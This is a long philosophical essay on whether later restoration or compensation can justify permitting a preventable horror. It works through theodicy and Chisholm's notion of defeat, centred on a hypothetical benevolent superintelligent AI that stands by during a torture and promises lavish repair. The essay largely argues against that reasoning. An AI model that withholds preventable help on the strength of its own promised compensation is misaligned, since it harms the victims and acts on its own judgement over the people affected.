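# Whether later repair or compensation can justify permitting preventable horrors

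## The claim to be judged and the case used to judge it

People who believe in a good God have long had to explain why he lets terrible things happen. One common answer is that he makes up for them later by bringing the victims to heaven, which is so good that their sufferings on earth are negligible by comparison. Any agent powerful enough to repair the harm it failed to prevent could give the same answer. The general claim is that an agent able to prevent a horror may let it happen, provided it later repairs the victim's losses in full. Repair can mean restoration, which gives back what the victim lost, or compensation, which gives her something else worth at least as much.

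Walls (2021) defends the claim in *Heaven and the Goodness of God*, arguing that heaven can redeem even the most ruined lives, and that a God who redeems them is justified even though the evils themselves are not. Swinburne (2025), in *Why a Christian God would permit so much human suffering*, defends a more guarded version, in which God can always compensate people with a long good life after death but may impose suffering only under certain conditions. Maitzen (2009), in *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism*, rejects the unguarded version, calling it "Heaven Swamps Everything", and thinks that a reward of any size has no bearing on whether permitting the suffering was justified.

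### What counts as a horror

The word "horror" has a fairly exact meaning in this debate, taken from the philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams, who thought that the usual defences of God worked, if at all, only for milder evils. In *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1989), she calls an evil horrendous if taking part in it gives us reason to doubt whether the participant's life can be a great good to that person on the whole. Her examples include slow death by starvation, torture meant to break down a personality, and unwittingly causing the death of those one loves best. People take part in a horror by doing it as well as by suffering it, so a torturer is also a participant.

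Under this definition, a horror gives everyone, not just the victim, a reason to doubt that the victim's life could be a great good to the victim. Adams clarified this after a critic, Stewart Sutherland, took her to mean the victim's own point of view. How a life has seemed to the person living it still counts for a great deal, but habitual complainers show that people can misjudge their own lives. The doubt is also only *prima facie*, meaning that further facts could remove it. A life could therefore contain a horror and still turn out to be a great good to the person who lived it, so the definition does not decide the matter against the defender of repair.

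### The argument

Call the powerful agent "the ruler". The case for permission then runs as follows.

1. The ruler can prevent the horror.
2. The ruler will fully repair the victim's losses afterwards.
3. A victim whose losses the ruler has fully repaired has no complaint left.
4. So the ruler is justified in permitting the horror.

Most of the moral argument depends on the third line. Walls quotes an earlier paper in which Adams makes a similar claim, that people who saw God face to face would have no claim against his justice and no complaint against his love. But "no complaint" can mean either that the victim does not feel like complaining or that she has no ground to complain. Maitzen imagines adults who were abused as children and now take drugs that leave them with no interest in complaining. They still have a legitimate complaint. So the third line helps the ruler only if it means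 that repair removes the ground for complaint, and a large part of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether repair can do that.

Even on that reading, the fourth line follows from the third only if we assume that an act is right when, in the end, nobody has grounds to complain of it. Someone could accept that the victim no longer has grounds to complain and still think the ruler should have acted at the time.

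A different version does not mention complaints. *Can Heaven Justify Horrendous Moral Evils?* (Lancaster-Thomas, 2023) reconstructs Walls's reasoning from two premises, that God justifiably permits a horror if the victim's reward is great enough and that heaven is great enough. In this version, the justification depends only on the size of the reward. The two versions differ over a victim who receives an enormous reward and still has an objection, for instance that nobody asked her.

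### The captive and the ruler

A man holds a woman captive and will torture her for three days. A superintelligent AI governs the place where this happens. It wishes people well, knows what the man intends, and could stop him without sacrificing anything. If it does not stop him, it will heal her afterwards and give her decades of a life she values more than the one she would otherwise have had.

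Writers on AI have imagined similar rulers. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. One features a "Protector God", an almost omniscient and omnipotent AI that maximises human happiness but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny. Preserving that feeling is a reason to hold back that does not depend on what the AI does for victims later, here called a further reason. The captive's case excludes all further reasons, because "no cost" includes costs to anyone's freedom or sense of control. This is unrealistic but useful, since it leaves later repair as the only thing that could make the permission right.

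Lancaster-Thomas gives a similar but more everyday case. A teacher leads young children into a garden full of gympie-gympie plants, whose sting is excruciating. She wears a protective suit and could easily clear the plants away, but she watches the children brush against them. She then promises them ice cream and a trip to a theme park, by which time the pain will have gone. Few people would think the treat justifies what she did. A defender of repair could reply that the teacher took the children into the garden, so she did more than fail to help, and that a day at a theme park is small compared with agony. Neither reply applies to the captive's case, because the ruler had no part in her capture and its gift is very large.

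The man causes the torture, and the ruler permits it. Permitting a harm here means not doing something that one knows would prevent it. Many philosophers think this difference matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Warren Quinn held that our right against others doing us harm is stronger than our right against their allowing it, so doing harm takes much more to justify. If Quinn is right, the ruler's conduct is easier to justify than the man's, and a repair that cannot justify permitting the torture could hardly justify torturing the captive.

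Others think the difference counts for little. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought neither man behaved worse than the other. James Sterba, whose argument against God's existence is the target of Walls's article, goes further where God is concerned. On Lancaster-Thomas's account, Sterba holds that God's permitting a horror amounts to committing it, because God could easily prevent it. The ruler could easily prevent the torture too. On Quinn's view, permitting harm is easier to justify than doing it, but Quinn accepted that an *unjustified* letting die may be as bad as an unjustified killing. A ruler who permits the torture without justification may therefore be as much to blame as one who commits it.

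### Putting numbers on the case

Numbers make the later arguments easier to follow. Zero stands for the life the captive would have had if the ruler had simply stopped the man. On her own scale, the torture counts for −80 and the ruler's later gift for +200. If the ruler stands by, she ends at −80 + 200 = +120, considerably better off than if the ruler had stopped the man. The exact values don't matter. Swinburne also uses arbitrary numbers, assigning 2 to a good state and 1 to a bad state when the good one is twice as good as the bad one is bad.

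The figures depend on measuring the torture and the gift on one scale, which some writers say is impossible. Walls, following Adams, says that closeness to God is incommensurate with every finite good and evil, so strictly they can't be weighed against each other. This view favours the defender of repair, since it means no horror could outweigh the reward.

Vitale (2012) reports in *Horrendous Evils and the Ethical Perfection of God* that Adams also held that horrors are so bad that no package of merely created goods could make up for them. An AI has only created goods to give. If Adams was right, the ruler can never reach +200, and the claim being judged would fail for a superintelligent machine even if it held for God. Vitale thinks that Adams gave little support for this view and points to Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing to a childhood illness and went on to lead an exemplary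 life. Keller's life does seem to show that Adams's general statement is too strong, but it is less clear that it tells us much about deliberate torture, where another person sets out to break the victim. Valuing the gift at +200 therefore makes an assumption in the ruler's favor that may be false.

### Why theodicy is the place to look

A theodicy is an account of the reasons that a perfectly good God could have for permitting evil; the word joins the Greek for "God" and "justice". Theodicy is relevant to a machine because it is the longest study there is of an agent with great power, knowledge and goodness who does not step in. We usually defend people who fail to prevent harm by saying that they did not know or could not help. Adams traces the lasting unease about God and evil to a suspicion, identified by the philosopher Nelson Pike, that every legitimate excuse comes from ignorance or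 weakness. An all-knowing and all-powerful God has neither excuse, and neither does the ruler, at least with regard to the captive.

The problem of evil has produced a wide range of answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* traces one of them, that hardship lets people grow in character, to the second-century church father Irenaeus, and finds another in Augustine, who took some evils to be punishment for sin. Other writers say that suffering brings people closer to one another or to God, or that God must allow it if people are to have free will. The appeal to the afterlife is closest to the captive's case. Many of the other answers give further reasons for permitting suffering, which matter when we ask whether repair could help justify permitting a horror even if it cannot do so alone.

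You don't need to believe in God to use this work. Vitale calls a theodicy "structurally promising" if, were its story true, God would be ethically in the clear. For that, God must wrong nobody and have a flawless character, which for Vitale includes love for each person as well as for humanity at large. Whether the story is believable is a separate question. We can likewise assume the ruler's story is true: if it really will heal the captive and give her those decades, has it wronged her, and does it care about her as it should?

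Some of what theologians say about God does not apply to a machine ruler. Adams denied that God has any moral obligations to human beings, arguing that the distance between an infinite being and a finite one is too great. Vitale calls this a minority view, and it would not exempt a machine, which is finite however capable it becomes. Swinburne argues that God has the right to impose suffering because he is our greatest benefactor, far ahead of parents or the state, which both depend on him to sustain the laws of nature. The ruler does not sustain those laws, so by this reasoning it might claim something like the much narrower rights of a good government.

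### Three questions about repair

Arguments about repair tend to confuse three questions: whether the victim ends up well off, whether the ruler was right to permit the horror, and whether the ruler owes her repair in any case.

By the figures above, the captive ends up well off, but the torture still harmed her. Vitale imagines someone dropping a bag containing five million dollars on you from a low-flying plane and breaking your arm. You may be better off from that moment on, but the bag still harmed you, because in one respect and for a time you are worse off than you would have been. A good ending also doesn't explain why anyone let the harm happen. Adams separates the "why" of God's permission from the "how" of his goodness to the victim. She concedes that we cannot even conceive of a plausible reason for him to permit horrors, and sets out to explain only the "how".

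Permitting suffering can also be right when the person who suffers does not come out ahead. Swinburne describes parents in a war zone with twin babies, one of whom will die without a bone marrow transplant from the other. The transplant will make the donor suffer greatly. Swinburne thinks it plausible that the parents may allow it, and the good that makes it right goes to the other twin. So we cannot tell from the sufferer's final balance, whether −80 or +120, if permitting the suffering was right.

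Those parents surely owe the donor twin every care afterwards, although they did nothing wrong. Parents who had let a child suffer for no good reason would owe the same care. Repair can be owed whether or not it was right to allow the harm, so the ruler's healing of the captive is no evidence that it was right to stand by. Walls says that God, as creator, is responsible for fixing the evils of the world. One can accept this and still think that compensating someone for a harm is different from justifying it.

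The claim then has to face a series of tests, which follow in this order:

1. What the repair gives back to the captive, what it leaves as it was, and how certain the ruler can be of delivering it.
2. Whether the later good only outweighs the torture, or "defeats" it, in Roderick Chisholm's sense that the whole is no worse for containing it.
3. Whether the good makes the captive's own life good, as opposed to the world at large.
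4. Whether the ruler could have given her the good without the torture.
5. Whether repair can complete a further reason that falls short by itself.
6. Whether anyone may make a person better off by way of a horror when the good does not save her from something worse.
7. Whether the captive's own acceptance, before or after, settles the matter.
8. Whether a promise of repair weakens the duty to prevent.

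## What the repair would restore, what it would leave, and how certain it is

Suppose the ruler tells the captive's family that it will put everything right. To judge the promise, they need to know each thing she stands to lose and what the ruler plans to do about it. The torture will damage her hands. She will have nightmares, and may find it hard to trust her husband or anyone else. She will also lose three days of her life, feel a great deal of pain, and suffer a serious wrong.

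The ruler has promised restoration, by healing her hands, and compensation, in the form of decades of better life. The +200 in her sum stands for those decades, so it measures only the compensation.

### The same ends or different ones

In *Theories of compensation*, the political philosopher Goodin (2010) distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the ends they already had, such as a sighted assistant for a blinded person or an artificial leg for someone who has lost one. Ends-displacing compensation gives people satisfaction from something else, such as a Mediterranean cruise for a bereaved person. Both aim to leave people as well off as before, but only means-replacing compensation lets them carry on with what they were doing.

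Many economists would see no reason to care about the difference, because someone who ranks two bundles of goods equally loses nothing by getting one instead of the other. Goodin replies that compensation can make a harmful policy acceptable only by answering a complaint about distribution, namely that some people lost out so that others could gain. But a person also distributes her time and care among her own projects, and an official who forces her out of one project and into another changes that distribution.

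Goodin gives two reasons for objecting to this. The first is that a person's life is more coherent when she can stick to her projects, though he admits that some people prefer a less coherent life. The second is autonomy. He gives the example of a man who sells your house without asking you. You have a complaint because you didn't agree to the sale, even if the man got an excellent price and truthfully says that you would have accepted it if he had been able to reach you.

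Goodin thinks we should still pay ends-displacing compensation when we have nothing better to offer. He allows that a policy may be right for other reasons, and denies only that such payments can make an otherwise wrongful policy right. He writes mainly about losses that governments inflict, but two of his examples are close to the ruler's case because they concern harms that governments fail to prevent. Paying £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper does not justify using that figure to decide whether to buy flak jackets. Nor should a council leave a dangerous street dark because lighting it would cost £3,000, while paying £1,000 to each of the two people whom rapists will predictably attack there would cost only £2,000.

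A defender of the ruler could answer that the captive gets far more than an equivalent. Goodin discusses a similar case. When the Roskill Commission was studying sites for a third London airport, it asked residents what price would just compensate them for moving away, and eight percent said that no price would. Goodin accepts that someone who got £5 million for leaving a £5,000 house would in some sense be better off, but the money would not replace lost friends, so he thinks that person would still have something to complain about. He seems right about the complaint, though as he says himself, there may still be good reasons to build the airport. In the captive's case the ruler has no such reasons, only the gift, most of which is ends-displacing.

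### Asking her before and asking her after

Full compensation means leaving the victim as well off, by her own ranking, as she would have been without the harm. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, notes that people also use a different baseline, the victim's position before the harmful act. The two baselines differ if, for example, the captive was ill when the man seized her and would have recovered within the month. Returning her to her earlier state would then leave her ill. Her sum avoids this problem because it is measured from the life she would have had.

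That baseline has a problem of its own. In *Baselines and Compensation*, Kamm (2003) discusses a driver who runs into a man and breaks his leg, so that he misses a plane that would have crashed and killed him. Compared with what would have happened, the accident left the man better off, which suggests that even a careless driver owes him nothing. Kamm thinks the driver may count the plane crash in his own favour only if it helps to explain the injury, for instance because he hit the man to keep him off the plane. A merely negligent driver therefore gets no credit for it. By the same reasoning, the ruler can't reduce its debt to the captive by discovering that she would have had a bad fall that week, especially since it could have prevented the fall as well.

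"By her own ranking" also does not specify when she does the ranking. Before the torture, the captive might say that she would not go through it for anything. Or she might rate it at −250, so that the gift, worth +200, would bring her total to −50. Thirty years later, happy in her new life, she might rate the same torture at −80, which with the same gift makes a total of +120.

A person can rationally value a loss differently before and after it happens. Goodin borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, about a woman with a 10 percent risk of breast cancer who would pay $5,000 for treatment that cut the risk to 5 percent. Her willingness to pay implies that a healthy breast is worth $100,000 to her. If an insurer then offered her $20 of cover for every dollar of premium, another $5,000 would buy the full $100,000. She could reasonably refuse and insure only her medical bills,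 because the money would not give her back the breast. The amount she would pay to avoid the loss is therefore a poor guide to how much she would value compensation afterward.

One reason to count the captive's later answer is that she then knows what both the torture and the new life are like, whereas beforehand she could only guess. But the ruler has to decide beforehand, and her earlier answer comes from values that the man has not yet had a chance to break. The later answer is also easy to manipulate. If the ruler erased every trace of the torture from her mind, she would report no loss, and the ruler would seem to owe people less the more it had made them forget. Courts face a similar problem when brain damage leaves a person unaware of what he has lost, and they may still award damages for the loss. Goodin explains this as deterrence, since injuring someone so badly that he cannot enjoy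 the money should not be cheaper than injuring him less severely. Anyone offered the ruler's promise should ask for both answers, and should be wary if only the later one is positive.

### What a superintelligence could mend

The captive's body is probably the easiest thing to repair. The ruler might regrow her nerves, and if it could not regrow a finger, a good artificial one would let her keep playing the piano. Goodin counts bodily integrity among the things that are largely irreplaceable once lost. Better medicine would make working hands more replaceable, but a man would still have cut into hers against her will.

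The pain is harder to repair, because the ruler cannot undo it by giving back something the captive used to have. She suffered it during those three days, and nothing done later changes how much it hurt then. Some people hope that forgetting would help. The ruler could treat her memories so that she recalled the torture without panic, or it could erase them. Erasure would remove her distress, but also her knowledge of what had happened and any memory of her own courage. She might then wonder why her friends had become so careful around her.

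Neither method undoes the pain. Suppose a surgeon offers you either an anaesthetic or a drug that paralyses you, lets you feel everything and then erases the memory. If forgetting cancelled pain, you would have no reason to prefer the anaesthetic. Forgetting does prevent the further suffering that memories cause, which may be most of the harm over a lifetime, so the ruler would have good reason to offer erasure if she wanted it. It might also remove her resentment but, like the drugs in Maitzen's example, would leave her with the same grounds for complaint.

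The captive's relationships depend on other people. The ruler could bring her husband home, explain her silences to him and give them both time, but he would still have to want to stay. If the ruler altered his feelings to make him stay, the ruler would have created his affection. Goodin says we value keepsakes and works of art partly for their history, so a perfect facsimile is still a fake. The same seems true of marriages and friendships. The captive may never be able to trust the ruler again, since she will know that it watched what happened to her.

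The wrong itself also needs repair. Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, reports that on the dominant view compensation cannot fully repair a moral wrong unless an apology or a punishment comes with it. She distinguishes compensation that expresses regret and apology from compensation that only makes good the loss. The ruler could punish the man, and could perhaps bring him to apologise. It can also say that it is sorry she suffered, but it cannot sincerely apologise for standing by if it believes that it was right to do so. If it was in fact wrong, that belief prevents it from giving her one of the things that, on the dominant view, she is owed.

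In a variant of the case, the man kills her on the third day. The ruler has a scan of her brain and a lifetime of her messages, and from these it builds someone with her memories and character. If a person consists of memories and character, the captive is alive again and receives the +200 herself. If being the same person requires the same living brain, she is dead, and the +200 goes to somebody new who remembers her life. The captive has then been tortured and has lost all her remaining years, and the new person's happiness, however great, does not compensate her.

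A familiar difficulty for the memory view is that the ruler could build two such people from the same records. They would live separate lives, so they could not be one woman, and neither would have a better claim to be the captive. Someone might accept this and say that the captive has two futures, but it is at least a reason for doubt. Incomplete records add to the doubt, because the ruler would have to fill the gaps by guessing.

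### Rescue by copying

In *Back to the Future*, Turchin bases a scheme of rescue on the idea that a copy is the same person. He wants an answer to suffering that nobody can now prevent, and begins with the screams he once heard from a burning house where a girl died behind barred windows. His scheme uses "observer-moments", which are a person's experiences at single instants. The original version, which he posted online as *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, runs roughly as follows.

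1. A person is in agony at a certain moment.
2. A benevolent superintelligence, perhaps in another universe, makes 1,000 exact copies of that moment.
3. None of the 1,001 can tell which one she is. Turchin relies on the self-sampling assumption, a rule that tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from everyone in your position. Each should therefore think it about 99.9 percent likely that she is one of the AI's copies.
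4. The AI gives its copies a next moment with less pain, and then a long and happy life.
5. If the original person is still suffering at the next moment, the AI does it again.

The obvious objection is that this creates a thousand new moments of agony for every old one. Turchin raised it in his post and suggested that very short pains should count for less, since people can bear a tenth of a second of almost anything. One commenter replied that a tenth of a second of pain is about a tenth as bad as a full second, with no further discount. Another thought that a plan to prevent suffering by simulating huge amounts of it might have gone terribly wrong.

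Turchin accepted the objection and changed the plan. In the revised version, the AI copies only the moment after the agony. For example, a woman is dying of cancer at midnight, and one second later there are a thousand people who remember being her, are not in pain, and have just learned that they are cured. The AI would not need a thousand copies, because making one at each step halves the person's chance of still being in the original place, which falls to 1 in 1,024 after ten steps.

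If one painless copy of the captive is made every second, then on Turchin's view she should expect to be out of the man's cellar within moments. But a woman is still in the cellar, and she goes through all 259,200 seconds of the three days. In the discussion under his post, Turchin concedes that the number of suffering moments does not fall, and says that the aim is to give each one an immediate way out. One commenter objected that a happy copy would feel like a completely different person. Another wrote, "The person who experienced suffering still experienced suffering." This second objection seems correct even if Turchin is right about identity, because if the copies are the captive, so is the woman in the cellar, and she was tortured for three days.

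The scheme also depends on other assumptions, including that everything possible exists somewhere and that benevolent AIs vastly outnumber cruel ones. Turchin thinks a sufferer who allowed for doubts about the philosophy would still give it a 10 to 50 percent chance of working. He also warns against making an AI carry out the plan before the AI has proved benevolent and can judge for itself whether the plan is any good. The plan is for people whom nobody could save at the time, whereas the ruler could save the captive by stopping the man.

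### What an uncertain promise is worth

The captive's sum so far applies only if the gift is certain. If the ruler delivers it with probability *p*, her expected value, meaning the average result over many cases like hers, is −80 + 200*p*. This is zero at *p* = 0.4 and +100 at *p* = 0.9. Turchin's range of 10 to 50 percent would put it between −60 and +20.

Repairs can also be late or incomplete. The table adds these troubles one at a time, with invented figures like the ones before.

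| What happens | Expected value | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|
| The gift comes in full or not at all | −80 + 200*p* | 0.40 |
| If the repair fails, the healing fails too, which costs her another 60 | −140 + 260*p* | 0.54 |
| She waits ten years for the gift, and each year costs her 5 | −130 + 200*p* | 0.65 |
| The gift is only half as good as promised | −80 + 100*p* | 0.80 |

If she waits ten years and the gift is only half as good, the expected value is −130 + 100*p*, which is negative even if the ruler is certain to deliver. Delay can also lower *p*. Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance that something ends the promise, such as her death or somebody switching the ruler off. The chance that the promise survives for 18 years is 0.95¹⁸, or just under 0.4. A gift due in 18 years would then fail to break even, even before counting the misery of waiting.

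Breaking even is also a low standard. With *p* at 0.4 and ten such captives, the ruler can expect four to end at +120 and six at −80. The average is zero, but the six have been tortured and got nothing for it. If the ruler had stopped the men, all ten would certainly have been at zero. Someone might take this gamble with her own life, but it is much harder to see why the ruler should take it with other people's lives.

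The probability *p* that the ruler will keep the promise is hard to estimate. The case stipulates that the ruler means well, but a person judging such a promise in real life can't assume this, and the ruler's failure to prevent the torture is evidence against it. Suppose you start out 90 percent sure that the ruler is benevolent, and you think that a benevolent ruler would allow a torture like this one time in ten, while an uncaring one always would. After watching it happen, you should be only about 47 percent sure (0.09 ÷ 0.19). If uncaring rulers never keep such promises, *p* can be no higher than that. Many believers would say that God's promises are certain, or that heaven is too great to compare with any harm, in which case even a small *p* might be enough. Neither claim applies to a machine that offers a finite gift.

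### Betting the climate

A present-day version of the promise is that we may accept climate damage now because superintelligence will undo it later. This claim combines two statements from the autumn of 2024. In September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay that listed "fixing the climate" among future triumphs. In October Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was asked about the energy that AI uses. According to TechSpot, he answered that we would miss the climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Altman was predicting a repair there, not offering it as a reason to put up with the damage. Schmidt did offer it as a reason, though he spoke of AI in general and not of superintelligence.

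Elsayed Ali (2025) quotes both men and calls such predictions wildly optimistic. He points out that Google and Microsoft advertise their use of AI for sustainability while their carbon dioxide emissions have risen by 48 and 29 percent, respectively. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, adds that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI, and asks whether the technology is worth the risk. The rising emissions show that the harm has come first, though they don't prove that AI will fail to solve the problem. The justification therefore depends on *p* and on what the repair would include.

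Schmidt is right that the baseline matters. If the world will miss its climate goals whatever happens, we should compare the bet with a somewhat less damaged climate, not a safe one. This makes his case better than the ruler's, since the ruler could prevent the whole harm. But further emissions would still do harm even if the world misses its goals.

A superintelligence might one day restore the atmosphere by taking the carbon dioxide back out, but that would not bring back people who had died in heatwaves, or a community that had scattered when the sea covered its island. *The Irreplaceability of Place* applies Goodin's division to the homelands that small island states' residents are losing, and argues that neither kind of compensation works for them. A homeland has historical, personal and sacred value that no substitute shares, and offering the islanders different ends may add to the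 harm.

The captive would at least receive the gift herself if it came. A farmer who loses his land to drought in 2030 may die before anything cools the planet, and the cooling will mostly benefit other people. For him, *p* is the probability that he lives to benefit from the repair, which could be close to zero even if Schmidt wins his bet.

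## Outweighed or defeated: Chisholm's test

If the ruler keeps its promise in full, the captive ends up at +120. With the same gift and no torture, she would have reached +200. However happy she becomes, she is still 80 worse off than she would have been without the torture, and the gift has only outweighed that loss. Some people hope a repair could do more, by making the torture part of something so good that it no longer counts as a loss.

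The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave that hope an exact meaning in *The Defeat of Good and Evil*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, published in 1969. He distinguished two ways in which a good whole can contain something bad. A separate good may *balance off* the evil, as the profit on one sale makes up for the loss on another. Or the whole may *defeat* the evil, because the evil is part of it in a way that makes the whole no worse.

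Adams illustrates defeat with a small patch of ugly colour in a beautiful painting, and Vitale with a brown blotch in an impressionist one. The blotch is ugly on its own, but the picture would lose something without it. By contrast, a gallery that hangs a splendid picture next to a bad one may look good overall, but it would look better without the bad picture.

### How a whole can differ from its parts

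If a painting's value were the sum of the values of its patches, an ugly patch could only make it worse. Defeat therefore depends on the principle that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, which the philosopher G. E. Moore called the principle of organic unities. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, recounts Moore's first example, a person's consciousness of something beautiful. Moore thought this very valuable, although neither the consciousness nor the object has much value by itself.

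In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore separates the total value of a whole from the value that arises only from combining its parts. If *X* stands for the value of the combination, then:

total value = sum of the parts + *X*

Zimmerman considers a case in which John is pleased at Mary's pain. If John's pleasure is worth +5 by itself, and his malicious pleasure as a whole is worth −10, then *X*, the amount added to the first value to get the second, is −15.

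Mary's pain doesn't account for the missing 15, because John may be mistaken about her, and his pleasure would be just as nasty if she were comfortable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* describes an example of Chisholm's own that uses this point. Someone takes pleasure in what he believes to be Smith's pleasure, and then takes an equal amount of pleasure in what he believes to be Jones's pain. His pleasure in Jones's pain is worth less than the same pleasure would be alone, yet it has no bad part that lowers its value, since Jones's pain may be imaginary. Chisholm called this the defeat of good.

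Chisholm's example of defeated evil is feeling pain at one's own bad behaviour. The pain is bad, but because the behaviour deserves it, the whole state may be less bad than the pain alone, and may even be good. This does not depend on a separate good that makes up for the pain.

Defeat can be partial or total. According to Zimmerman, Chisholm would say that a whole partially defeats the goodness of a pleasure if the whole is good but less good than the pleasure, and totally defeats it if the whole is not good at all. We can divide the defeat of evil in the same way. Suppose the pain of remorse has a value of −10. If *X* is +6, the whole is −4 and the defeat is partial, but if *X* is +10 or more, the whole is no longer bad and the defeat is total.

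### The captive's sum

Lemos (1994), in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, quotes the definitions that Chisholm gave in a later book, *Brentano and Intrinsic Value*. They only require us to say which of two things is better, so they would work even if nobody could put numbers on good and evil. A whole defeats some of the badness of an evil when it meets two conditions:

1. The evil is a bad part of the whole and is worse than the whole.
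2. If the whole has a good part that is better than the whole, that good part belongs to the evil itself.

The second condition takes into account evils that contain something good, such as the man's delight in cruelty, which contains pleasure. The captive's torture contains nothing good, so in her case the condition means that no part of the whole may be better than the whole itself.

Chisholm also used "part" in a strict sense, in which one state of affairs is part of another only if the larger one cannot obtain without it and nobody can conceive of the larger one without conceiving of it. The torture is not part of the decades of good life that the ruler gives the captive, because we can easily think of them without it, but it is part of "enjoying those decades after being tortured".

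If the values of the torture and the gift simply add up, *X* is zero and the whole is worth −80 + 200 = +120. The torture, at −80, is worse than the whole, so the case meets the first condition. But the gift, at +200, is better than the whole and is not part of the torture, so the case fails the second condition, and the gift only balances off the torture.

A bigger gift would not change the result. A gift of +1,000 makes a whole of +920, still 80 less than the gift alone. For any gift *G*, the whole is worth *G* − 80 + *X*, which is at least *G* only if *X* is at least 80. The size of the gift cancels out, so a defender who appeals to an enormous reward does nothing to show that the torture is defeated.

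| Value of the combination, *X* | The whole | Compared with the gift alone (+200) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +120 | 80 worse | The gift balances off the torture |
| +50 | +170 | 30 worse | The gift balances off the torture |
| +80 | +200 | Equal | The whole defeats the torture |
| +110 | +230 | 30 better | The whole defeats the torture |

The result for +50 seems a little harsh, because the combination makes up more than half of the loss but, by Chisholm's definition, defeats none of the torture's badness.

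Vitale describes defeat in terms of replacing the horror with its "neutral negation", which is its not happening. If the whole would be better after the replacement, it has not defeated the horror. Without the torture, the captive has 0 + 200 = +200, which is better than +120, so the replacement test gives the same answer as Chisholm's definition. Any *X* would also disappear, because there would be no torture for the gift to combine with, so *X* has to reach 80 on this test too.

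The replacement test and Chisholm's definition can disagree, however, as they do about punishment. Suppose the man's crime counts for −80 and his suffering in prison for −20, but *X* is +30 because he deserves to suffer. The whole is worth −70, which is less bad than the crime alone, and it has no good part, so by Chisholm's definition the punishment has helped to defeat some of the crime's badness. But if we take away the crime, the man suffers in prison for nothing, which is unjust but surely not as bad as the torture and the punishment together. Someone deciding whether to permit the crime should use the replacement test, because it compares the whole with what there would be without the crime.

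### Whether outweighing is ever enough

Chisholm thought that a theodicy had to show that evils are defeated. Langtry (1993) reports this claim and disagrees with it in *Some internal theodicies and the objection from alternative goods*.

The claim has an obvious problem when applied to human beings. Adams mentions a mother who lets her child undergo painful heart surgery because nothing else will save the child's life. If the pain is −30 and the rest of the child's life is +500, the whole is +470, and the life would be better without the pain. The mother was plainly right to allow the surgery, even though the rest of the child's life outweighs the pain without defeating it.

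She was right because surgeons cannot save the child painlessly. Chisholm was writing about a God without that limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the standard answers he rejected is that some evils are necessary means to good ends. An omnipotent God could reach the same ends by other means. If a good merely outweighs an evil, the whole would be better without the evil, and a being who can do anything has to explain why it did not leave the evil out.

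Langtry may still be right, because some goods might outweigh an evil and be impossible to have without permitting it. Freedom is the usual candidate. Suppose people's freedom is worth +100 and the crimes they freely commit come to −40. The whole is worth +60, less than freedom alone, so freedom only balances off the crimes. But if even God could not give people freedom without letting them commit crimes, he might still be justified in permitting them. Chisholm answered that God could have made a world in which everyone always freely chooses the better action. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga denies this, arguing that if creatures are free in the fullest sense, their choices partly determine which world comes about. If Plantinga is right, Chisholm's demand is too strong as a general rule.

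This does not help the ruler much. Nobody's freedom is at stake in the captive's case, and the ruler's only defence is the gift. The ruler still has to explain why the captive is 80 worse off than she could have been, unless it could not have given her the gift without the torture, which is a later test.

Chisholm's own solution, which he offered only as a possibility, was that some of the world's evil is needed to make good things better, and the rest is defeated. He thought a wise theodicist, asked whether the world's evils really are defeated, "would say that he doesn't know". That answer is enough for someone who only wants to show that God and evil could exist together. But the ruler has to decide on the first day whether to stop the man, and if it lets him go ahead because something might defeat the torture, it risks letting her suffer for three days when nothing will.

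### Doubts about organic unities

Zimmerman doubts that any of this requires organic unities. He suggests that people find them only because they overlook some parts of the whole. Suppose Jane feels pain at Mary's pain, and we think Jane's compassion is good even though her own pain is bad. Perhaps the whole has a further part, Jane's having an appropriate emotion, which is good enough to outweigh her pain. The value of the whole would then be the sum of the values of its parts.

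His argument about malicious pleasure is different. When John enjoys Mary's pain, Zimmerman sees nothing good in it, not even the bare fact that John is pleased. He thinks "John is pleased" is too incomplete to have any value, good, bad or neutral, until we know what John is pleased about. If so, the whole contains no good to defeat. Other philosophers have objected that defenders of organic unities suffer from "evaluative schizophrenia", because they have to welcome John's pleasure while deploring the state it belongs to. In a later chapter, *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil*, Lemos rejects this objection, along with the charges that the principle is incoherent and that the usual examples do not support it.

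We can judge the captive's case without settling this dispute. Suppose Zimmerman is right about compassion, and that Jane's pain is worth −50 and the appropriateness of her feeling +70, for a total of +20. By Chisholm's definition, the appropriateness has only balanced off the pain, because it is better than the whole. But if we replace Jane's pain with nothing, the appropriateness goes too and the total falls to zero, so the whole still passes the replacement test. In the captive's case, the defender has to find something worth at least 80 that would not exist without the torture, whether we call that extra value a hidden part or the value of a combination. Zimmerman suspects that little of importance depends on whether organic unities exist, since both sides usually agree about how good the wholes are.

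### Which repairs could defeat the torture

Healing the captive's hands does not pass the test. It reduces her loss, but healed hands are no better than hands that were never injured. The decades of good life do not pass either, because they would be worth at least as much to her without the torture.

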